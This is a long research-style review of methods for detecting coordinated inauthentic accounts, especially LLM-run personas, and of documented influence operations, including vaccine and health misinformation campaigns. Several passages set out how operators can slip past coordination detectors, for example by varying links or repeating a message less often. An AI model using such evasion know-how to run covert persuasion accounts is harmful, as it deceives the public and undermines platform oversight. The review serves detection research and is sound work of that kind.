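The weights in Pacheco's method deal with most of this. In the example, half of all accounts share any given popular story, so its weight is $\log 2\approx 0.69$. About 1,020 accounts share any given obscure link, so its weight is about 4.6. Two accounts with 8 popular stories in common and nothing else have a similarity of 0.02, while two with 8 obscure links in common have a similarity of 0.78. Without the weights, both pairs would have a similarity of 0.40.

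Pacheco and colleagues also suggest a more formal test, which they left for later work. A program shuffles the record of who shared what many times and counts how often a pair of accounts is as similar in the shuffled data as in the real data. If the shuffle preserves how much each account shares and how popular each link is, two accounts will not look suspicious just because they share a lot or share popular links.

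Timing tests require a similar choice of window. For the cryptocurrency data, Pacheco's team compared accounts by the half-hour periods in which they posted. Shorter periods would have produced fewer coincidences but also fewer matches, and whole days would have produced many false matches. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes another application, in which two accounts matched only if they retweeted the same tweet within ten seconds of its appearance. The right window depends on the platform. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) studied 195 public Telegram channels and found that half of all forwards came within about two hours of the original post and one in ten within roughly two minutes. A two-minute window that looks strict on another site would catch a good deal of ordinary forwarding on Telegram.

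### Sequences of actions

*TRACE-Bot* measures how far an account's sequence of actions compresses, ignoring the text and when the actions happen. A program codes each action as a letter, such as P for a post, S for a share and R for a reply, so a script that repeatedly posts once and then shares twice produces PSSPSSPSS. After 300 actions, a compression program can replace the string with something like "PSS, 100 times", which takes a few bytes.

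For an account without a fixed loop, the limit depends on how often it uses each action. If it takes action $i$ with probability $p_i$, independently of what came before, the average number of bits needed per action is at least

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

If someone posts, shares and replies equally often, each action takes 1.58 bits to encode, so a string of 300 actions, stored as one-byte letters, compresses to about 20% of its original size. If someone shares 90% of the time and divides the rest equally between posts and replies, each action takes only 0.57 bits and the string compresses to about 7%, which is closer to the script's result than to the varied user's. Many ordinary people mostly share, and the record of someone who only shares compresses as well as any bot's, so a detector that treats compressibility as a sign of automation will flag them.

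Sequences can also link accounts to each other. Digital DNA, a method that Cresci and colleagues proposed in 2016, looks for the longest run of actions that accounts have in common. Here, too, the length expected by chance depends on users' habits. Two people who each take 1,000 actions and use all three types equally will typically have a matching run of about 12. For two people who share 90% of the time, the figure is about 60. A matching run of 60 actions is therefore weak evidence of a link if nearly all of them are shares.

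An LLM that chooses an account's actions based on what it reads won't repeat them in a fixed loop. *TRACE-Bot*'s record of actions, for example, was nearly useless for detecting simulated accounts run by an LLM. But those accounts still had a common purpose, and researchers disagree about whether that leaves them similar enough to detect.

### The argument over varied personas

Schroeder and colleagues make the pessimistic case in the version of their paper that *Science* published in January 2026. A "swarm" of LLM agents can pursue one objective while each agent has its own persona and memory, uses local slang, varies its tone and posts on its own schedule. This largely removes the similarity that older detectors look for. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a co-author, considers full-scale swarms still theoretical, according to UBC Science's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026).

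The arithmetic of chance overlap partly supports them. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally popular links, an operator could have each fake account share only two campaign links, along with 18 others picked at random. About 6% of independent pairs of accounts would also have two or more links in common. Among 100,000 accounts, that amounts to 290 million innocent pairs, so the campaign's pairs don't stand out. The operator needs more accounts, however. Posting campaign links 1,000 times this way takes 500 accounts, whereas 50 would be enough if they shared nothing else. Running the extra accounts was a lot of work when people had to write for each one, but LLMs have removed most of that work.

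However, all 500 accounts shared the same two links, and only about 38 of the 100,000 accounts would share any particular two by chance. A detector would therefore find the group if it counted how many accounts shared each combination of links instead of comparing accounts in pairs. The operator could respond by giving the accounts different links that support the same claim, so that they have only the claim in common.

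Critics of the pessimistic view argue that this last similarity is hard to remove. Stuff's *swarms of ai bots can sway people* (2026), an article by researchers who design coordination detectors, argues that agents' underlying objectives often expose them even when the agents look different. Pacheco's team reasoned similarly in 2020. They expected operators to paraphrase posts with a language model such as GPT-2, and predicted that the paraphrases would keep the same hashtags because the campaign would still target the same audience.

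*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* found very similar patterns in campaigns from several continents that posed as grassroots movements. It gives two reasons. Hired participants don't believe in the cause, so they put little effort into making their accounts distinctive, and any information campaign has to coordinate its message. LLMs undermine the first reason, since a program can write a 500th persona in as much detail as the first. The second still applies, but it is of limited help in detection because people who sincerely agree with a campaign's message repeat it too.

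Schroeder and colleagues recommend that platforms continuously monitor for unusual coordination, which they call the "imperfect fingerprints" of swarms, even though they expect operators to respond by training agents to imitate the statistics of real grassroots movements. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) goes further and calls such manipulation "fundamentally difficult to detect". It bases this claim on properties of the agents, such as their resemblance to people and ability to adapt to context. Its simulations measure shifts in belief, not detection. To find out how hard detection is, researchers have to create campaigns and try to detect them.

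### Simulated and planted campaigns

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a social network with 50 LLM agents. Ten were campaign agents, told to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 were ordinary users modelled on real Twitter accounts, and half of them opposed the candidate. The researchers ran each of three versions three times. In the first, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were, and in the third, they met regularly to vote on strategy.

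| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Strategy meetings | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the posts they shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Similarity of the text they wrote | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Share of re-shares that went to campaign agents | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |

The first column matters most for the dispute because it shows that a common goal was enough to produce measurable similarity. Agents that had never been told about each other shared the same posts more often than ordinary agents did, and 82% of their re-shares went to fellow campaign agents, which made up less than a fifth of the other accounts.

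This comparison makes detection look easier than it may be, though. The 0.11 appears to be an average over all pairs of ordinary agents, and slightly more than half of those pairs contain one supporter and one opponent of the candidate. If supporters and opponents shared almost nothing, pairs on the same side would average about 0.23, not far below 0.28. A real detector has to tell a campaign from sincere supporters of the same cause, and the gap between those two groups might be small.

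The campaign agents also had no reason to hide, since their instructions were to spread the hashtag. In their strategy meetings, several urged everyone to adopt shared key phrases, which is very poor advice for avoiding detection. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026), the university's account of the research, emphasises that such conversations seem genuine because every post is slightly different. They might well fool a human reader, but a program could pick up a text similarity of 0.89 against 0.62. Orlando and colleagues measured similarity but did not test whether a detector could use it to find the ten agents.

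Antonakaki and Ioannidis did run detectors, and their experiment is more informative. They collected 1.07 million messages that the 195 Telegram channels posted between March and August 2025. Most were in English or Russian, and about a fifth were about the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. They added campaigns written by an LLM to this real traffic, so they knew which messages belonged to a campaign. They varied the campaigns' style (copied text, paraphrases or translations), timing and size.

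Three common types of detector look for identical text, shared links and synchronised posting. They failed once a campaign reworded its messages, dropped the links or staggered its posts. This confirms the central claim of Schroeder and colleagues for the older methods. The researchers then tried semantic similarity. A multilingual model turns each message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar numbers even in different languages, and the detector looks for channels whose messages are unusually close. This method detected loud campaigns, including those that had translated their messages, but not quiet ones.

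Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right. A shared message survives paraphrase and translation, as critics of the pessimistic view predicted, but detectors can distinguish a campaign from other people discussing the same war only if it repeats that message often enough. An operator can evade even the best of these detectors by repeating the message less often. Because this reduces what each account can achieve, the detectors may still limit campaigns they can't find.

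Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated copy of the Telegram channels, with an LLM agent in place of each one. The copy followed the daily rise and fall in messages better than simple statistical models did, with a correlation of 0.86 against 0.64. But when the researchers planted campaigns in it, every detector failed. The agents' ordinary messages were about 40 times more alike in meaning than those of the real channels, so the campaigns did not stand out from them. The same problem could affect any simulation in which LLMs play the innocent users as well as the campaign, including the one by Orlando and colleagues. The similarity figures from that simulation may reflect how an LLM imitates ordinary people as much as how campaigns behave.

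Another approach looks for concentrations of AI-written text. *Lost in Transformation*, by Christian Grimme, Pohl and colleagues, had already reported that simple similarity measures no longer detect campaigns written by LLMs. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, *PLOS ONE*, 25 November 2026) scores each message for signs of AI authorship, then adds up the scores by user, time window and topic. Grimme tested the method on GPT-written messages embedded in streams of real posts. Of the detectors compared, RoBERTa, the type of small language model that Trokhymovych and colleagues also trained, performed best. The combined method found clear patterns in the synthetic campaigns.

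Adding up a text detector's results over many posts helps because errors on individual posts average out. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of human posts, it will flag about 50 of 1,000 human posts on a topic in one hour, and rarely more than 70 by chance. If it flags 120, something has changed, although nobody could say with confidence which of the 120 an LLM wrote. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If a news event led hundreds of people to paste from the same formal press release, the count could rise without any AI.

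Grimme then applied the method to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found that AI-written text and signs of coordination both became more common, whether the posts were grouped by user, time or topic. This is weaker evidence than the synthetic tests, because nobody knows which of the real posts were AI-written or coordinated. More people were using chatbots in 2024 for every kind of writing, which makes the increase in AI-written text plausible but also means it doesn't show that campaigns were growing. Better evidence of that would be AI-written posts concentrated in particular groups of accounts more than general chatbot use would explain.

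### False alarms among patients and activists

Coordinated inauthentic behaviour means that accounts act together while hiding who runs them or that they are linked. Coordination detectors measure only whether accounts act together. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cautions that not all coordinated patterns come from manipulation, and the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre for the digital society, notes that repeatedly sharing similar content at the same time doesn't prove manipulative intent.

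Health communities are especially likely to trigger false alarms because their members have narrow interests. If two people with the same rare disease each share 20 articles in a year, chosen independently from the 50 relevant to them, they will have 8 in common on average. In the calculation with 1,000 links, the odds of such an overlap were 6 in 10 billion, but in this group it is the typical result. Giving popular links less weight makes the problem worse, because hardly anyone outside the group shares these articles, so each match counts heavily.

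Organised activity adds to the resemblance. A charity may send its members ready-made posts for an awareness day, with a shared hashtag and a suggested time to post. Parents who oppose a vaccine mandate may agree in an open group to post before a vote. Pacheco and colleagues mention social movements that coordinate hashtags, and share buttons on news sites, which produce identical messages from people who have never met. The largest cluster they found on 22 October 2018 was 404 accounts that had tweeted through an app called Backfire Trump, which sent President Trump a message whenever someone died from gun violence. The app posted on behalf of its users, so the accounts were coordinated and their tweets automated, but many may have belonged to gun control supporters who had chosen to take part.

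External events can also lead people who aren't coordinating to post at the same time. On 13 June 2025, the first day of the war between Iran and Israel, the Telegram channels that Antonakaki and Ioannidis followed posted 10,201 messages about the region's conflicts, ten times the median for that summer. A vaccine recall or a child's death in a measles outbreak could cause a similar burst, and a detector calibrated on quiet weeks would wrongly flag it as a campaign.

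In the Telegram experiment, false positives from semantic similarity affected some political perspectives more than others. The same could happen in a vaccine debate. If opponents of a vaccine rely on a few websites while supporters draw on hundreds of newspapers and health agencies, opponents' posts will overlap more even when nobody directs them. A researcher who used the same threshold for both sides would then report more coordination among opponents, and might call them inauthentic.

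Combining coordination with AI-text detection can still flag real people. If 300 members of a patients' group each asked a chatbot to help them write a post about cuts to a treatment, the posts would probably be similar in meaning, contain AI-written text and appear in the same week. They would then show all the signals that Grimme's method combines, even though every account belonged to a real patient. Schroeder and colleagues recognise this grey area and suggest that openly used AI tools could help people who lack time or fluency in a language to take part in public debate.

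None of the tests above measured how often detectors flag patient groups, though this would be fairly easy to do. A researcher could run a detector on several patient organisations and on openly organised groups for and against vaccines, then use the results as the baseline instead of randomly chosen users. To be flagged, a suspected campaign would have to look more coordinated than these groups do, even when a charity is promoting its awareness day.

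Some traces also have fewer innocent explanations than others. A shared interest in a disease is unlikely to explain why accounts take turns using the same username, so Pacheco and colleagues prefer traces like this that are suspicious in themselves. For other traces, they recommend inspecting each cluster by hand. With a health topic, the inspector should look for a public call to action and for signs that people have concealed a connection, because false claims about a vaccine are not evidence of either. These checks require records of many accounts at once, which few outsiders can obtain. If a campaign's LLM-operated accounts join a real group's day of action, the cluster will contain accounts from both the campaign and the group, so the inspector still has to judge each account separately.

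## Accounts run by language models on real platforms

Since 2023, university researchers, social media companies and AI developers have exposed networks of accounts that used LLMs on real platforms. Most of these networks promoted political content or cryptocurrency, not health claims. Investigators usually found them through an operator's mistake or through records that only a company holds. The kinds of bot detectors that score well on benchmarks played almost no part in finding them.

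### The fox8 botnet

The fox8 accounts accidentally posted ChatGPT refusals, which often contained the phrase "as an AI language model". Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for that phrase and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts from October 2022 to April 2023. The phrase alone was weak evidence that a language model ran an account, because about three quarters of the 100 accounts they inspected seemed to belong to people quoting or sharing ChatGPT's output.

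The botnet was identified because some of the suspicious accounts repeatedly linked to three websites that looked like news outlets, one of them called fox8.news. All three domains were registered within two days in February 2023. The sites shared an IP address, took their articles from established media, and prompted visitors to install suspicious software. Of the 9,112 accounts, 1,140 had linked to at least one of the three sites, and these were labeled the fox8 botnet.

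ChatGPT wrote tweets and replies for the accounts. Yang and Menczer suspect that a simple program, not the LLM, decided how often each account tweeted, replied or retweeted, because the mix was so similar across accounts. The operators supplied the instructions and added selfies stolen from other sites to the profiles. The accounts also boosted each other. A random pair of them was about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as a random pair of the other accounts that had posted the phrase.

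Botometer flagged almost none of the 1,140 accounts at a threshold of 2.5 on its five-point scale. GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, gave nearly all the tweets, even the refusals, a probability close to zero of being AI-written. OpenAI's own text classifier identified the refusals, but its scores for the other tweets were spread across the whole range. Averaging those scores for each account worked better, with an F1 of 0.84 on fox8-23. Yang and Menczer then applied this averaging method, with the same threshold, to 1,986 random Twitter accounts, and it flagged 815 (41%). They inspected the 250 highest-scoring accounts and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the classifier scored even "thank you" and "amen" above the threshold.

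The botnet was probably larger than 1,140 accounts. Yang and Menczer counted 1,205 revealing tweets, barely more than one per account. If such tweets were that rare, other accounts in the network probably never posted one, and the search would have missed them. Follower counts suggest a rough upper limit of 6,000 accounts. On average, about 14 of an account's 74 followers were among the known bots, and the limit assumes that all 74 were bots and that the bots followed each other evenly.

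Researchers at Clemson University found a second network partly through the same kind of mistake. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes at least 686 accounts on X that used LLMs to reply to real users about US elections, mostly posing as conservatives. According to RSN's *An AI-Powered Bot Army on X Spread Pro-Trump and Pro-GOP Propaganda*, a republished NBC News report, the researchers connected the accounts through their metadata, what they wrote, and whom they replied to. Several accounts sometimes attacked the same target together. The accounts also replied to posts about sport, which made them look more like ordinary users.

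Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024) reports that the operators began with ChatGPT and switched in June 2024 to Dolphin, a freely downloadable model with fewer restrictions. A model that refuses fewer requests leaves fewer refusal messages in posts for investigators to search for. Posts written with either model drew relatively little engagement.

A post that appears to reveal an account run by a language model can also be fake. OpenAI investigated an X post that seemed to expose a Russian troll running on its models and concluded that AI probably did not write it. The post had received five reposts and three likes, but tweets about it spread at least a thousand times further and prompted press inquiries.

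### Personas that a model directs

In April 2025, Anthropic exposed a commercial operation with more than 100 political personas. The operators defined the personas and the political aims, which varied by client, and used Claude to decide when each account would comment on, like or share other people's posts. Anthropic found the activity in its own records of how customers used Claude. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but no post went viral. The operators seem to have preferred slow, steady contact to viral posts.

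Anthropic described a more intrusive case in its September 2026 report. Operators linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group also known as the MEK, copied a real activist's Telegram account. They had Claude read about 8,400 of his posts, imitate his style, and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who were apparently unaware of the impersonation. The operators also sent a fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. Human reviewers and a committee approved the network's material. Anthropic discovered the operation through an internal investigation. Outsiders would have had little chance of detecting it because the conversations were private and the profile and writing style came from a real person.

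University of Zurich researchers conducted the best-known test of whether users notice such accounts, without telling the subjects. From November 2024 to March 2025, they ran accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. One LLM estimated a user's age, gender, politics and other traits from past posts, and another used the estimate to write a tailored reply. A researcher read each reply before it was posted. The accounts posted more than 1,000 comments and earned more than 100 "deltas", which users award to comments that change their minds.

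The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment after they had finished it, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. No user had exposed it. Reddit said it had already detected many of the accounts, but did not explain which signals it had used. People reading one reply at a time may well miss an account that the site can identify from login records.

The moderators objected that users had not consented and that the forum bans undisclosed AI-generated comments. They also objected to the invented identities, which included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. According to the moderators, the researchers had also switched to personalised arguments without going back to the university's ethics committee, which had reviewed a milder design. The researchers replied that society needs to know how persuasive these systems are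 and that they had screened every comment for harm. Screening limits the risk from harmful comments, but it doesn't answer the objection about consent. Reddit's chief legal officer called the project improper and highly unethical, the university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish its results.

### How investigators rate reach

AI companies usually rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which is based on how far content has travelled, so analysts don't have to measure changes in people's behaviour. Ben Nimmo published the scale through Brookings in 2020, when he was an investigator at the research company Graphika.

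| Category | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| One | Activity in one community on one platform |
| Two | Either several platforms or several communities, but not both |
| Three | Spread through several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Coverage outside social media, such as in the mainstream press |
| Five | Amplification by celebrities or other prominent people |
| Six | A policy response or a call for violence |

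A high rating doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, because a politician who denounces a hoax helps raise its rating even if nobody believed it.

A low rating can also mislead. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that try to go viral but not those that can succeed without wide exposure. It quotes Anthropic's remark, made about the 2025 persona service, that such operations also need measures of relationship building and community integration. For example, Anthropic put the MEK operation in Category Two, but a false message from a trusted friend could matter a great deal to an activist in Iran, even if few people receive it. An LLM-operated account that joined a patients' forum and spent months giving advice could likewise matter a great deal to the patients there, even if it reached few people.

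Fake engagement also complicates the ratings. OpenAI assessed one network that had posted two TikTok videos with a total of 25,000 likes. Tweets from its main account typically received around 10,000 views. These figures would have put the network at the low end of Category Three, but it had used ChatGPT to write many of the comments on its own posts. OpenAI said it would lower the rating if the likes and views also turned out to be fake.

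Ratings for early AI-assisted operations were low. In May 2024, OpenAI reported five of them and rated none above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). OpenAI later found that a network flooding Facebook comment sections never got more than single-digit likes, shares or replies on any comment OpenAI could identify. The hoax about the Russian troll, by contrast, reached the upper end of Category Three.

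### Operations reported in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers nine influence operations. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two more, and OpenAI described another two in October. The table shows seven of these thirteen operations.

| Operation | What the LLM produced | What people did | How the company found it | Category |
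|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan politics | Tweets in batches of 50 | Chose the topics, arguments and hashtags | Tip from OpenAI to Anthropic | One |
| Bangladeshi politics | Headlines, fake news stories, image prompts | Set up the software and rotated 29 Claude accounts | Anthropic's internal investigation | Three |
| UAE, against the Muslim Brotherhood | Briefings, human rights reports, UN testimony, files on politicians | Set the aims and paid for about 300 social media accounts | Anthropic's internal investigation | Three |
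| China, on US data centres | Comments, images, code for managing accounts | Set the themes and wrote strategies for avoiding detection | ChatGPT records, matched to posts on X | One |
| China, on US tariffs | Comments and cartoons | Set the themes, languages and length | ChatGPT records, matched to posts on X | One |
| Russia, in Latin America | Mainly reports to superiors, plus some forgeries | Ran a fake research centre | ChatGPT records, checked against published material | Five |
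| Iran, on the war with the US | Polished articles, pitches to editors, comments | Ran seven fake journalists | ChatGPT records, checked against published material | Four |

A Kenyan operator told Claude to make each batch of tweets look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The operator used the same template to advertise shops. The operator had already decided on the message and used Claude to produce many tweets that sounded natural. The tweets circulated only among a group of fake accounts and local influencers on one platform. Anthropic looked for the operation only because OpenAI had warned it about someone who had returned to ChatGPT after being banned.

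The Bangladeshi operation was far more automated. A program called fake_news_3.py prompted Claude for 15 headlines, three fabricated stories and 15 image prompts at a time, and other software turned the results into audio and video. A second script scheduled videos on YouTube a month ahead. The videos promoted the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024, to rural viewers, many of whom could not read well. Unlike social bots as usually described, the accounts were video channels that had no persona and did not need to reply to anyone, so a detector that looks for strange conversation or repetitive posts would have had little to examine.

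Anthropic's Category Three rating for these videos looks too high. It saw matching videos on several channels across Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, but found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond those channels' audiences. It put a Malaysian operation with about 1,000 fake X accounts in Category Two because the operation had used several platforms but had not spread into real communities. The evidence of spread in the Bangladeshi case seems no stronger. A one-category difference between two campaigns may therefore reflect the analyst's judgement more than the campaigns' reach.

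Anthropic linked the UAE operation with high confidence to government officials. One person reused a standing file of instructions for Claude across hundreds of sessions. Most of the output was documents for officials and institutions, and the roughly 300 social media accounts were only one branch of the effort. At least some of the accounts made mistakes that an outsider could have spotted. On 4 June 2026, a group of X accounts posted near-identical graphics under the hashtag #SudanIslamists.

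It is unclear whether the UN testimony had any effect. Anthropic refers to ghost-written testimony delivered at a live session of the UN Human Rights Council in its list of general trends, but says in its account of the UAE case that it cannot confirm that any of the testimony reached its intended audience. The second statement is more specific and probably safer to rely on.

The two Chinese operations in OpenAI's June report came closer to running social media accounts. In the data centre campaign, the operators asked ChatGPT for short comments that blamed AI for household electricity bills, then posted them on X through accounts posing as Americans. They also asked for code to log in to several platforms and manage interactions there. OpenAI doesn't say whether they ever used the code, so the evidence is much better for automated writing than for automated behaviour. Most of the posts OpenAI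 found got little or no engagement.

The tariff campaign shows why provider records alone can miss much of a network. OpenAI connected it to other X accounts that falsely claimed someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. None of those accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI linked them to the campaign because they reposted its messages and because accounts from both groups had quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours. OpenAI had an interest in this case because it was the company under attack, though it also said the attack had failed.

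The two October operations had the highest ratings and depended less on fake social media accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Russian one "Dark Clark", after the invented head of its research centre, and the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines". The centre's employees in Latin America apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and they wrote most of its material themselves. Other forgeries reached more people, including a fake recording of a water company employee saying that Bolivia's government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*.

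The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to report their work to their superiors. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) adds that they sometimes claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with. Because these reports were an unreliable source on reach, OpenAI compared the claims with published material. One claim that held up was that a Peruvian school hosted an event featuring the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera after operatives impersonated an education authority. A Polish news site covered the event, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

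The Iranian operators used ChatGPT both to write batches of comments for social media and to polish long articles by the fake journalists. The comments got few likes, views or replies. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the articles appeared almost 100 times in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. However, Johnson reports that the articles often drew few comments or reactions, and an outlet's follower count is a poor measure of how many people read a particular article. The Category Four rating is based mainly on where the articles appeared.

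In both October cases, OpenAI found that stories planted in established media reached more people than fake accounts did. Darren Linvill, one of the Clemson researchers, told NPR that AI had been a shortcut for the Russians but more valuable to the Iranians, because it made their writing good enough for real publications. An operator with weak English may gain more from better writing than from additional accounts with no followers.

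### X's 200,000 accounts

In late August 2026, X announced that it had found a Chinese "bot farm" of about 200,000 accounts. About 200 of them had posted about AI data centres, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). X said some posts blamed data centres for higher electricity prices and others contained AI-generated cartoons of data centre operators getting rich.

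X disclosed little else. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, Renée DiResta, who used to analyse such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, asks how much engagement the 200 accounts got, what the other 199,800 did, and whether the 200 were a dedicated campaign or one theme in a much larger spam operation. It was also unclear what X had done about the network. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reported a takedown, but DiResta thought X had only implied one. She adds that some politicians were already saying that 200,000 accounts, rather than 200, were manufacturing opposition to data centres.

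The best evidence that an LLM was involved comes from TechSpot, which noticed that at least two of X's example images had already appeared in OpenAI's June report. Some of the 200 accounts therefore probably belonged to the network that had used ChatGPT. Linvill reconstructed part of the activity and found that it had almost no audience.

DiResta contrasts the announcement with one from October 2022, when Twitter gave outside researchers the posts of six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the US midterm elections. The researchers could calculate that 84% of the tweets (592,333 of 705,864) had received no likes. Nobody outside X can make the same calculation for the 200,000 accounts.

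### The operations nobody catches

These operations were all detected or, in Zurich's case, disclosed, so they are unlikely to be typical. Searching for refusals finds operators who don't read what they post. An AI company finds customers who explain their plans to its model, and Linvill thinks that having ChatGPT write their reports helped get the Russians caught. An operator who avoided both mistakes would be much harder to find.

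The way investigators find operations also affects the reach they measure. Anthropic shut down several operations before they could gain an audience, so the low ratings of those operations are weak evidence of what they would have achieved if left alone. The fox8 and Clemson networks are more informative because they ran until outsiders noticed them, and neither seems to have attracted much of a following. However, both networks are old given how quickly LLMs change.

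Provider records can also miss parts of an operation. Anthropic says that it loses sight of an operation once the content goes live, and then relies on public research and other companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that more and more operators use several models, so each company may see only a harmless-looking part of the work.

Campaigns that use open-weight models may leave no provider record, because anyone can download such a model and run it on their own computers, where no company logs the prompts or can close the account. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that China's "cyber special operations" emphasise running Chinese open-weight models locally, and it could not explain why the two groups in its June report had used ChatGPT instead. If most Chinese operations run local models, the ones OpenAI caught are exceptions.

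Investigators have to find these operations in other ways. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that leaked documents revealed the work of GoLaxy, a Chinese company that seems to have used generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. An opinion piece in the Salt Lake Tribune (2025) connects the company's public platform to DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. Similarities between posts can also expose a network, whichever model wrote them. Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes at least 400 X accounts that posted slightly different versions of the same political messages.

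The number of reported cases therefore says very little about how common LLM-operated accounts are. In principle, two companies could estimate the total by comparing their lists, as ecologists do when they catch, mark and recapture animals. If one company finds $n_1$ operations, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both lists, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N}=\frac{n_1\,n_2}{m}$$

With 20 operations on one list, 30 on the other and six on both, the estimated total is 100 operations. But the formula assumes that each company searches independently, and Anthropic learned of the Kenyan case through a tip from OpenAI. Shared tips increase the overlap, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out any operation that used only open-weight models, because it could not appear on either list.

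## Documented campaigns on health topics

Most of the LLM-run networks that investigators have exposed promoted political messages or cryptocurrency. The best-documented health cases are a covert military campaign against a vaccine, a large group of Facebook accounts with AI-generated doctors, and mass responses to government consultations on vaping and tobacco. The table summarizes the evidence for each case, and no case has good evidence of all four features.

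| Case | Automation | Language model | Coordination | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military in the Philippines, 2020–21 | X said so, but published no data | No evidence | Yes | Yes |
| AI doctors on Facebook, 2026 | No direct evidence | AI video, but unknown authorship of the scripts | Unclear | Yes |
| UK vaping consultation, 2023 | Yes, according to the health department | No evidence | Very likely | Yes |
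| EU tobacco tax consultation, 2025 | Disputed | No direct evidence | Some | Disputed |
| EU tobacco products consultation, 2026 | No evidence of automatic sending | Yes | Yes | Partial |

### The US military's campaign against a Chinese vaccine

In the spring of 2020, the US military began using fake social media accounts to turn Filipinos against Chinese medical aid, including Sinovac's COVID-19 vaccine. According to Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), soldiers and contractors at an air force base in Tampa, Florida, posed as Filipinos online. Their slogan, in Tagalog, was "China is the virus". One post called Chinese masks and vaccines fake. The World Health Organization later approved Sinovac's vaccine, which was less effective than the American vaccines.

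The evidence that the military ran the campaign is strong. Former officials described the accounts to Reuters, which then found at least 300 matching accounts on X, almost all opened in the summer of 2020. A senior defence official acknowledged the secret propaganda but gave no details. X had also used IP addresses and browser data to trace more than 150 fake accounts to US Central Command and its contractors in Tampa. That part of the operation targeted Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East with claims that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin. Sinovac said its vaccine contained no pig products.

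It is less clear how much of the activity was automated. When Reuters asked X about the 300 accounts, X removed them and called them a coordinated bot campaign, citing activity patterns and internal data that it did not publish. But people often use "bot" for any fake account, and Reuters' sources said staff used the accounts. Both descriptions could be accurate if staff wrote the posts and used software to schedule them.

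Reuters' investigation contains no evidence that the campaign used a language model, and the campaign ended more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An LLM could have written the Tagalog posts more cheaply, but the military had enough people to write them without one. The campaign still met the full definition of a health misinformation campaign, so a search limited to LLM-operated accounts would miss campaigns like it.

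Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether the posts dissuaded anyone from getting vaccinated. The fake accounts together had tens of thousands of followers. The Philippines' low vaccination rate is poor evidence of the campaign's effect. Only 2.1 million of the country's 114 million people were fully vaccinated by June 2021, but a controversy over a dengue vaccine had already damaged trust in vaccines, and Sinovac's vaccine had been available there only since March.

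### AI-generated doctors on Facebook

*From Doctors to Healers* (2026), an investigation by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, identified 232 Facebook profiles and pages that gave health advice in English or Spanish. Together they had more than 81.5 million followers. Of these accounts, 84 (about 36%) posted videos in which AI-generated characters posed as doctors. In 37 cases the account itself claimed to belong to a doctor, with names such as "Dr Rafael Vega" and profile pictures of people in white coats.

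All 29 Spanish-language doctor accounts published misinformation about illnesses, and 12 published unsupported claims about cancer. They claimed that coffee could stop cancer, that turmeric could destroy colon cancer, and that mRNA vaccines caused "turbo cancers", a term with no medical meaning. The accounts made money by sending people to other sites to buy supplements, guides and books. One video, with more than 19,000 views, claimed that four fruits starve cancer cells and offered an ebook to anyone who commented "NATURAL". Many people commented the word, and one thanked the doctor for his advice.

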